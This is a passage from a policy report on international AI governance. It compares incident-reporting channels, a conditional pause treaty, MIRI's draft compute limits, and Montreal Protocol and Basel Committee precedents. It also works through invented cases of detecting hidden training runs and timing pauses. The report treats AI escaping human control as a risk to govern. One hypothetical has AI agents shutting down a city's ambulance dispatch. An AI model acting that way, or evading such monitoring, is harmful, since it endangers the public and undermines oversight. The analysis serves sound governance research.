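| | Consultation | Commitment | Conditional element |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China channel and dialogue | Talks about risks, testing and human control | To hold the talks and open a channel | Use of the channel after a "serious" incident, not yet defined in public |
| Paris call | Exchange of information, and a study of a new body for cooperation | Disclosure, outside evaluation and a common test framework | Warnings after serious incidents and perhaps shutdown of failing systems |
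| Manchester Compact | Negotiations in the G20 | None yet | None yet, though the institute's standards could supply thresholds |

### OpenAI's proposal for linked standards

Countries that promise to warn one another of serious incidents also need a common scale for rating severity. Suppose two governments agree to report anything at level 3 or above, but one rates an intrusion without data theft at level 2 and the other rates it at level 4. Only the second would report such an intrusion, even though both would be complying with the agreement.

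OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, proposes a mechanism to connect national and international standards for frontier models, along with common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*, the standards could cover models' abilities, progress towards recursive self-improvement, human oversight of automated research, and severity levels and thresholds for reporting. OpenAI wants the United States to lead and would build on existing networks of countries such as Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea.

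In outline, national safety institutes would agree on how to measure a danger and what counts as good evidence that safeguards work. Each government would then decide whether to write these standards into its own law. OpenAI said explicitly that the standards would not automatically create licences, compulsory reviews before release or approval requirements.

Twelve days earlier, OpenAI had seemed to want more. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for compatible international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop". He also called for mandatory rules in the United States, arguing that AI-accelerated research requires more than voluntary commitments. The two texts are consistent if international standards define the danger level and national laws require developers to stop there. But a country that adopted the standards without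 such laws could measure how dangerous its models were and still let developers continue. OpenAI's later proposal contains no international commitments, though it would make them easier to write.

China is not among the countries that NDTV Profit lists. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. If each power builds standards with its own partners, their scales may diverge, and a warning between Washington and Beijing would need them to match. Technical staff could fix this with fairly little effort by publishing a table that converts one scale into the other.

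### Amodei's third step

Amodei also wants agreement with China, but on different terms. His three-step plan ends with the United States pursuing coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He welcomed the incident channel as a step toward that coordination.

Export controls matter to the plan because they affect how long American developers can slow down before China catches up. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead and cut their pace by half. If Chinese developers continue at full speed, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after 18 months. If a chip shortage holds Chinese developers to 80% of full speed, the lead shrinks by 0.3 months every month and lasts 30 months. With these invented numbers, the controls add a year of slower development without China having to promise anything. They could also give China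 a reason to negotiate, if it thinks American developers will otherwise get too far ahead to catch.

The Chinese government sees the controls differently. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". To Beijing, an agreement that limits everyone's pace while the controls stay in place could look like a promise to remain second. Amodei's plan rules out offering chips, the most obvious concession, in exchange.

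The United States could still offer its own restraint. Whether that is enough depends on what Chinese leaders fear. A verified American slowdown is worth a good deal to them if they mainly fear losing control of AI, or an American lead that grows through recursive self-improvement, but much less if they mainly fear dependence on foreign technology. The public statements of 2026 don't settle which fear is stronger, since Chinese officials speak of development and governance together.

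The controls also make some cheating harder to detect, because a state that has to smuggle chips learns how to hide them. If it could buy them openly, inspectors could count its orders and deliveries. A treaty that relied on a register of chips might therefore have to offer both sides a legal supply.

### Two proposed treaties

Two proposals from researchers go much further than any of these governments have. One would bind states to stop if evidence shows that AI has become too dangerous. The other would stop the most dangerous work immediately.

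#### A conditional treaty

Otto Barten, director of the Dutch non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, proposed a conditional AI safety treaty in the Time essay *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* (2024). Member states would agree to halt dangerous training within their borders once AI comes too close to escaping human control. Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Barten developed the idea in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), after reviewing other treaty proposals.

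Their version sets a threshold of computing power above which developers must accept audits of their models, information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes oversees the audits and has the authority to pause development if it finds the risks unacceptable.

Under a conditional treaty, which requires a pause only if the evidence justifies one, governments don't have to agree today on how dangerous AI is. Suppose a pause would cost a country $400 billion, and its government sees only a 5% chance that the evidence will ever justify one. An immediate ban would cost the full $400 billion, while the conditional treaty would cost $20 billion on average, plus the price of the audits. A government that takes the danger more seriously would expect to pay more, but would also expect more safety in return.

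The condition will be hard to apply. A government that signed because it thought a pause unlikely would now face the whole $400 billion and have a strong reason to dispute the evidence. The United States and the Soviet Union took six years to agree about a building that both could see from space, and evidence that a model might escape control will usually be less clear. If a pause requires a unanimous decision by the network, the country with the leading developer can block it, and if a majority is enough, that country may leave the treaty.

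Whether the treaty would trigger a pause therefore depends largely on who has to prove what. The British institute wrote in a November letter that AI could outpace human control, but that this remained "highly uncertain". The letter would probably not trigger a pause if the treaty required proof of danger. But if developers had to prove that their safeguards were adequate, the institute's finding that no reliable evidence of this exists for much more capable systems would be enough to stop anyone from building one.

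The network would also need China. The present network of institutes grew out of a group of American allies and partners and did not include China when it started. Before a pause became necessary, members would have to pass laws that let them order one, since a country that began legislating only after the trigger might take as long as the United States took to open its chemical plants to inspection.

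#### An immediate limit

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, wrote the 2025 draft agreement discussed earlier, which includes a rule on switching off unverifiable chips. They don't think the world can safely wait for a trigger, because nobody knows how close superintelligence is. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits AI training from the start.

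No member may allow a training run above 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ may go ahead under monitoring. Further training of an existing model has a lower limit of 10²³. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. That is 20 times the 10²⁴ limit. Under the draft, people may still use existing models as long as the coalition considers them safe.

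Members must register and monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, the chips that Nvidia sold for the largest training runs in 2023. The threshold is this low because training is limited to 10²⁴ operations. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of full speed, 16 of them need about five years to reach that limit. A smaller cluster would take longer, so its owner could not easily exceed the limit before someone noticed.

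The draft by MIRI's researchers would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, because better methods reduce the computing power a model needs. Epoch's researchers estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 20 times the permitted amount today would fit under the limit in about three years. A technical body serving the coalition would update the limits and run the inspections. Members could respond to a country that tries to build superintelligence anyway with measures ranging from sanctions to force as a last resort.

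| | Conditional treaty | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| When development stops | After the institutes find the risk unacceptable | When the agreement takes effect, for runs above the limit |
| Role of the computing threshold | Decides which developers face audits | Decides which training runs are legal |
| Who applies the rules | An international network of AI safety institutes | A technical body serving a coalition led by the United States and China |
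| What inspectors examine | Models, security and company governance | Mainly chips and what they are doing, along with forbidden research |
| If the danger is smaller than feared | Members lose little beyond the cost of audits | Members give up years of progress |
| If the danger comes suddenly | The pause may come too late | The limits are already in place |

The research ban is probably the weakest part of the MIRI draft. Inspectors can count chips, but a new training method may exist only in a few people's heads or on a whiteboard. Governments would have to watch researchers closely, and critics will reasonably object that states could use such powers against other science or dissent. The provision on force raises a different worry, because a strike on another nuclear power's data centre could start the kind of war the agreement is supposed to help prevent. Supporters can reply that a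 clear warning makes a strike less likely to be necessary and that losing control of superintelligence would be worse than the risk of conflict, but a reader who doubts the second claim has little reason to accept the first.

Amodei's view that a stop is infeasible is also an objection to this draft, and MIRI's researchers partly concede it. They write that the political will for their agreement doesn't yet exist, and that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective if states wait.

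The conditional treaty requires less of governments at the start, but it needs almost as much preparation as the MIRI draft. If a pause is to begin within weeks of a trigger, members must already have registers of where the large clusters are and inspectors who can check that they have stopped. The MIRI draft includes the same registers and inspectors, so a government unsure which of the two it would eventually prefer could begin with these.

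## Ways to combine consultation with commitments

Information from registers and inspectors helps only if someone has the authority to act on it. A joint oversight body can let each member decide how to respond, apply a rule the members agreed on in advance, or make the decision itself.

### Four designs

Under consultation alone, members discuss their plans and the dangers they see, and each then decides for itself what to do. The US-China dialogue has worked this way so far.

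Under consultation with pledges, each member also publishes its own promises. The body may help members word and compare them, but it doesn't apply them. SAFA, as reported, would mostly fit here. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, uses the term "if-then commitments" for promises that depend on a model's capabilities. These commitments have had some effect. In 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that further tests might show the models had crossed a threshold. But few developers firmly promise to stop. xAI, for example, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system. When Stelling and colleagues graded 12 developers on this point, the best four scored 50% and the other eight scored 25% or less.

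Under consultation with triggers, members promise one another that they will all respond in the same way if a particular event happens, and an outsider determines whether it has. Felstead lists a pause of this kind among ways for developers to work together.

The members or a legislature can delegate to the body the power to order a delay, even for a danger nobody foresaw. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a more automatic version, a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs above a set amount of computing power worldwide.

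| Design | What members give up | What the body must be able to see | How a decision is made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation alone | Some secrecy about their plans | Whatever members tell it | Each member decides for itself |
| Consultation with pledges | The chance to break a promise without embarrassment | Published promises and auditors' findings | Each member decides whether its own promise applies |
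| Consultation with triggers | The freedom to carry on after an agreed event | Proof of the event and of what each member did next | An evaluator confirms the event, and members carry out the agreed response |
| Delegated power | The last word on training or release | Members' computing power, training runs and internal use of models | Officers or a majority of members order a delay |

If a joint oversight body can order a delay but knows only what members tell it, it has to rely on information from the member it may need to stop. Members that want a stronger body therefore have to accept more inspection first.

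### The Montreal Protocol

Governments protected the ozone layer in two stages. In March 1985 they adopted the Vienna Convention, which mainly committed them to do research and exchange information. In September 1987 they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. The protocol took effect in January 1989. Lawyers call a treaty like the Vienna Convention a framework convention. Cass-Beggs and others have proposed one for AI, with nine possible protocols, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety*.

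Members of the Protocol can tighten its limits without negotiating a new treaty. The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, in its current form, sets out the procedure:

1. At least every four years, members assess the limits with the help of expert panels on science, technology and economics.
2. The secretariat circulates any proposal for tighter limits at least six months before the members meet.
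3. Members try to reach consensus. If they can't, two-thirds of those voting must agree, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
4. The decision binds every member, even one that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

Originally, the winning side had to represent at least half of the members' consumption. An amendment of June 1990 replaced that rule with the double majority (United Nations Environment Programme, *Annex II*, 1990). An AI body could adapt the idea by requiring separate majorities of the leading developers and of the rest, so that neither group could impose limits on the other.

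By most accounts members have never needed to vote, though the possibility of a vote may have helped them agree. In 1990 they decided to end CFC use by 2000 instead of halving it, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. Members can change limits this way only for substances already in the treaty. Adding a new substance requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

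The treaty also made tighter limits the default. *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018) reproduces the original text, under which the 50% cut would apply unless a two-thirds majority, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. A few reluctant members therefore could not block the cut.

Trade rules put pressure on outsiders. From January 1990, members had to ban CFC imports from non-members, and from January 1993 they had to ban exports to them. But UNEP's *Article 4* lets members keep trading with a non-member if they determine that it fully complies and has submitted data to prove it. Developing countries with low consumption were also rewarded for joining. They got ten extra years to comply, and a fund paid for by richer members covers their agreed additional costs.

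Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, and countries have phased out about 99% of the substances it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover around the middle of the century. The treaty probably isn't the only reason for this progress, since some countries had already restricted spray cans and chemical companies were developing substitutes.

The record includes one serious breach. Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2018 that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government acted. Scientists could detect the breach, though years late, because the gas spreads through the air, but they could not detect a forbidden AI model this way.

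*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to clear scientific consensus, alternative technologies and financial help for poorer countries. It notes that AI moves faster, involves more kinds of actors and affects competition more immediately. Speed alone would be a serious problem. Members of the Protocol adopted tighter limits on 29 June 1990, but these took effect only on 7 March 1991 (*Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows about fourfold in those eight months.

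A single holdout could also do more harm with AI than with ozone. Damage to the ozone layer depends on total emissions, so a small country that stayed out of the agreement did little harm. But one AI developer outside an agreement could cause the disaster that all the others are trying to prevent.

### The Basel Committee

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (BCBS) has no power over anyone, but it has shaped banking law in most of the world. The central bank governors of ten large economies set it up in 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt left foreign banks unpaid. It now has 45 members, made up of central banks and banking supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, according to *International organizations*, a page from Poland's financial regulator, KNF.

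Under the BCBS's *Charter*, decisions require consensus and "do not have legal force". The committee usually meets three times a year. It publishes each draft standard for comment, normally for 90 days. Members then commit to writing the final standard into their own law by a set date and to letting the other members review how well they have done it. Each representative should be senior enough to commit their institution. The Frontier Model Forum's board does not meet that standard, because it consists mostly of policy staff.

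The committee's first capital standard, in 1988, set a minimum for international banks of capital equal to 8% of their risk-weighted assets, to be met by the end of 1992. More than 100 countries eventually adopted it. *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* confirms that countries outside the committee widely apply its standards. Countries adopted the 1988 standard partly through persuasion and partly because they feared that their banks might lose access to New York and London, since the United States and Britain had agreed on a common standard of their own in January 1987.

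Peer review has had less force. In 2014 the Basel Committee's reviewers graded the European Union "materially non-compliant" with the newer Basel III standards, but the EU faced few consequences beyond embarrassment. Members completed those standards in December 2017. The EU began applying most of the final part in January 2025, and the United States had still not adopted its version by then.

Wide adoption also doesn't prove that a standard measures the right thing. Northern Rock, a British bank, comfortably met its capital requirement in mid-2007 but needed rescuing that September because it ran out of cash, a risk the standard didn't cover. A limit on perplexity could fail for a similar reason if developers made their models more dangerous after pretraining.

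The comparison with AI is weakest on membership. Basel's members are public authorities that can already give orders to banks in their own countries, so they can carry out what they agree to. A body made up of AI developers would be more like banks writing their own capital rules. Government AI institutes would be better members, but most can't order a developer to do anything. Nobody yet knows how to measure a developer's margin of safety, either, in the way that accountants can measure a bank's capital.

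### Three invented cases

Suppose there are six frontier developers, A to F, and A is several months ahead.

#### The leader refuses to join

B to F set up a body without A, which owns 30% of the developers' computing power.

| Design | What happens | Who decides | Where it stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation alone | The five compare plans and invite A to observe | A decides whether to come | If A declines, nobody learns its plans |
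| Consultation with pledges | The five publish promises, and A may publish its own | Each developer | Promises that depend on rivals' conduct start to loosen |
| Consultation with triggers | The body checks whether enough developers have joined | The members, through the minimum they set in advance | If the minimum is 80% of computing power, no promise takes effect |
| Delegated power | The body can delay B to F | Its officers, or a regulator if a law created it | A contract doesn't bind A, and a national law doesn't reach it abroad |

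If the leading developer doesn't join, the other five fall further behind the developer most likely to build a dangerous model first. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) avoids this problem by assuming that the NATO countries and China all sign, which leaves out only states with far less ability to build frontier AI.

Members of an oversight body could copy the Montreal Protocol's trade rules and withhold shared security information, chips or cloud services from a developer outside the body until it accepts the limits. They could also copy the protocol's exemption and treat the developer as a member if evaluators confirm that it complies, which would help if it objects to the body rather than to the limits. But rivals that jointly refuse to deal with a competitor risk an antitrust case, so a government would probably have to impose the restrictions. Even then, a developer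 with its own chips and data centres could hold out for a long time.

#### The cause is unclear for two weeks

AI agents shut down the ambulance dispatch system of a large city. Their behaviour suggests they run on a frontier model, but investigators don't trace them to C until day 14.

- Under consultation alone, the developers talk on day 1 and search their own records. Each decides whether to suspend its agents. C's records are poor, so it finds nothing and carries on.
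- Under consultation with pledges, each developer checks its own promise. The promises cover harm from a developer's own models, so no one has to act until day 14, when C does.
- Under consultation with triggers, the wording decides the outcome. If the trigger is a confirmed link to a member, everyone waits until day 14. If it is any unexplained attack above an agreed severity, all six suspend agents with internet access on day 1, for three days. After that the promise has run out and the cause is still unknown.
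- Under delegated power, a duty officer orders the same suspension on day 1, and four of the six members must vote to extend it. The design stalls if three members refuse, or if one wins a court order against the suspension.

If a suspension costs each developer $10 million a day, two weeks would cost the six of them $840 million, though five had nothing to do with the attack. The body could reduce this cost by releasing any developer once an evaluator is convinced by its records that its agents were not involved. If two developers are cleared after four days and two more after seven, the total falls to $500 million. This would also give every developer a reason to keep good records, because those with good records would be released first.

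But if the attackers used a stolen model or one from outside the body, none of the four designs would stop the attack, and the suspension would only help rule out the members.

#### A suspected hidden training run

The members have agreed to pause large training runs. A former employee of D then reports that D is running one at a rented data centre.

| Design | What happens | Who decides | Where it stalls |
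|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation alone | The others question D, which denies it | D | Nobody can check, as with the Krasnoyarsk radar |
| Consultation with pledges | D's evaluator asks to see the records | D, unless its pledge covers rented chips | D says the data centre is outside the evaluator's task |
| Consultation with triggers | D must hand over all its computing records within seven days, and a refusal counts as a breach | An evaluator | The agreed penalty frees the other five to resume training |
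| Delegated power | The body orders D to switch the chips off until inspectors have checked them | The body's officers | D or the data centre's owner refuses, and the body needs a court or government to act |

Triggers can help members confirm the breach quickly, but the penalty may restart the race. The members could first try a smaller penalty, such as forfeiting a deposit. To deter D, the deposit would still have to be large compared with what D could gain from a breach.

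The time available also shrinks as a pause continues. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause frontier AI while their computing power keeps doubling every six months. At the start, a follower six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the paused leader. After two years, the gap in capability is the same, but the follower would need only 5.74 months because it has more chips.

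The leader has to discover the secret work and respond within that time. The less time it has, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth once the time falls below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause:

| Change to the example | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries also do matched safety research that the other can verify | Month 25.5 |
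| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't begin |

These dates depend on assumed payoffs and on a scenario that Gan presents as an illustration rather than a forecast. The more reliable general point is that members need to inspect faster as a pause goes on, or limit the growth of computing power during it. The same reasoning applies to companies, and any delay in the response-time chain uses up part of the window.

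### An illustrative sequence

The same six developers could combine these elements over about two years. In this illustration, with invented numbers, they want a common waiting period for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

#### Months 1 to 6: consultation sets the measure

The members agree on a test made of research projects that would each take a skilled person a month. If any member's model completes half of them, no member may use a model at that level to build its successor for 60 days. They publish the draft for 90 days of comment, as the Basel Committee would.

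The main objection is that developers would choose the limit that later restricts them, so they have a reason to set it too high. If task length doubles every four months, setting the limit at projects twice as long would postpone the first waiting period by about four months, and setting it at projects eight times as long would postpone it by a year. A government institute could instead propose the limit, which would apply unless four of the six members rejected it. This would use Montreal's default, although four developers could still block the limit.

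#### Months 7 to 9: members deposit conditional promises

Each developer can give the body a promise that takes effect only if enough others make the same one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the Council of Europe's AI convention has a similar condition, requiring five ratifications, and describes the convention as the only binding international instrument on AI.

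Suppose that F refuses, and the others require these numbers of fellow members:

| Developer | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other members required | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

As in the three-developer example, the body removes any promise whose conditions aren't met. E requires five other developers to commit, but there are only four others, so E drops out. D needs four others and now has three, so it drops out too. A and B each need three others and now have two, so they also drop out, which leaves C alone and no promise in effect. If E had required four others instead of five, all five promises would have taken effect. The body should therefore tell developers when a small change in their terms would save the agreement, and let them revise their promises before it announces the result.

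Antitrust law is the biggest obstacle to this step, because the deposited promises are plainly an agreement among rivals to delay something. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether such an agreement counts as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection. Members could make a favourable letter from the Justice Department another condition of their promises, but then the promises might never take effect.

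#### From month 10: evaluators confirm the trigger

Each member must test a new model before using it in its own research. Suppose C's model completes 52% of the projects in month 11. C reports this and keeps the model out of research while two evaluators from different organisations repeat the test. If they can't show within 14 days that the model is below the limit, the trigger counts as met and the 60 days begin. This happens without a vote by the members, even if the evaluators still disagree.

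The weakness is that C might start using the model without testing it, in which case evaluators wouldn't hear about the trigger and couldn't confirm it. Embedded evaluators could compare C's test reports with records of which models run on its chips, but only if C's agreement gives them access to those records. For this check to work, the members must grant that access before they deposit their promises.

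#### Months 18 to 30: law replaces the promises

By then legislators could see whether the test works and what disadvantages a waiting period has. They could write the body's standard into law by referring to it, which *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) calls incorporation by reference. F would then have to comply as well, and the promises among rivals could lapse. A law that names a fixed version of the standard will soon be out of date, but one that refers to the current version lets a private body change the law, so a public agency should approve each revision.

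Other countries would need their own laws. An international version could take longer, since almost four years passed between the Vienna Convention and the first binding limits on CFCs.

Like talks, the promises could also give legislators a reason to delay, and F would remain free to race. Members could set their promises to expire after month 30, but if legislators missed that deadline, the members would be free to race too.
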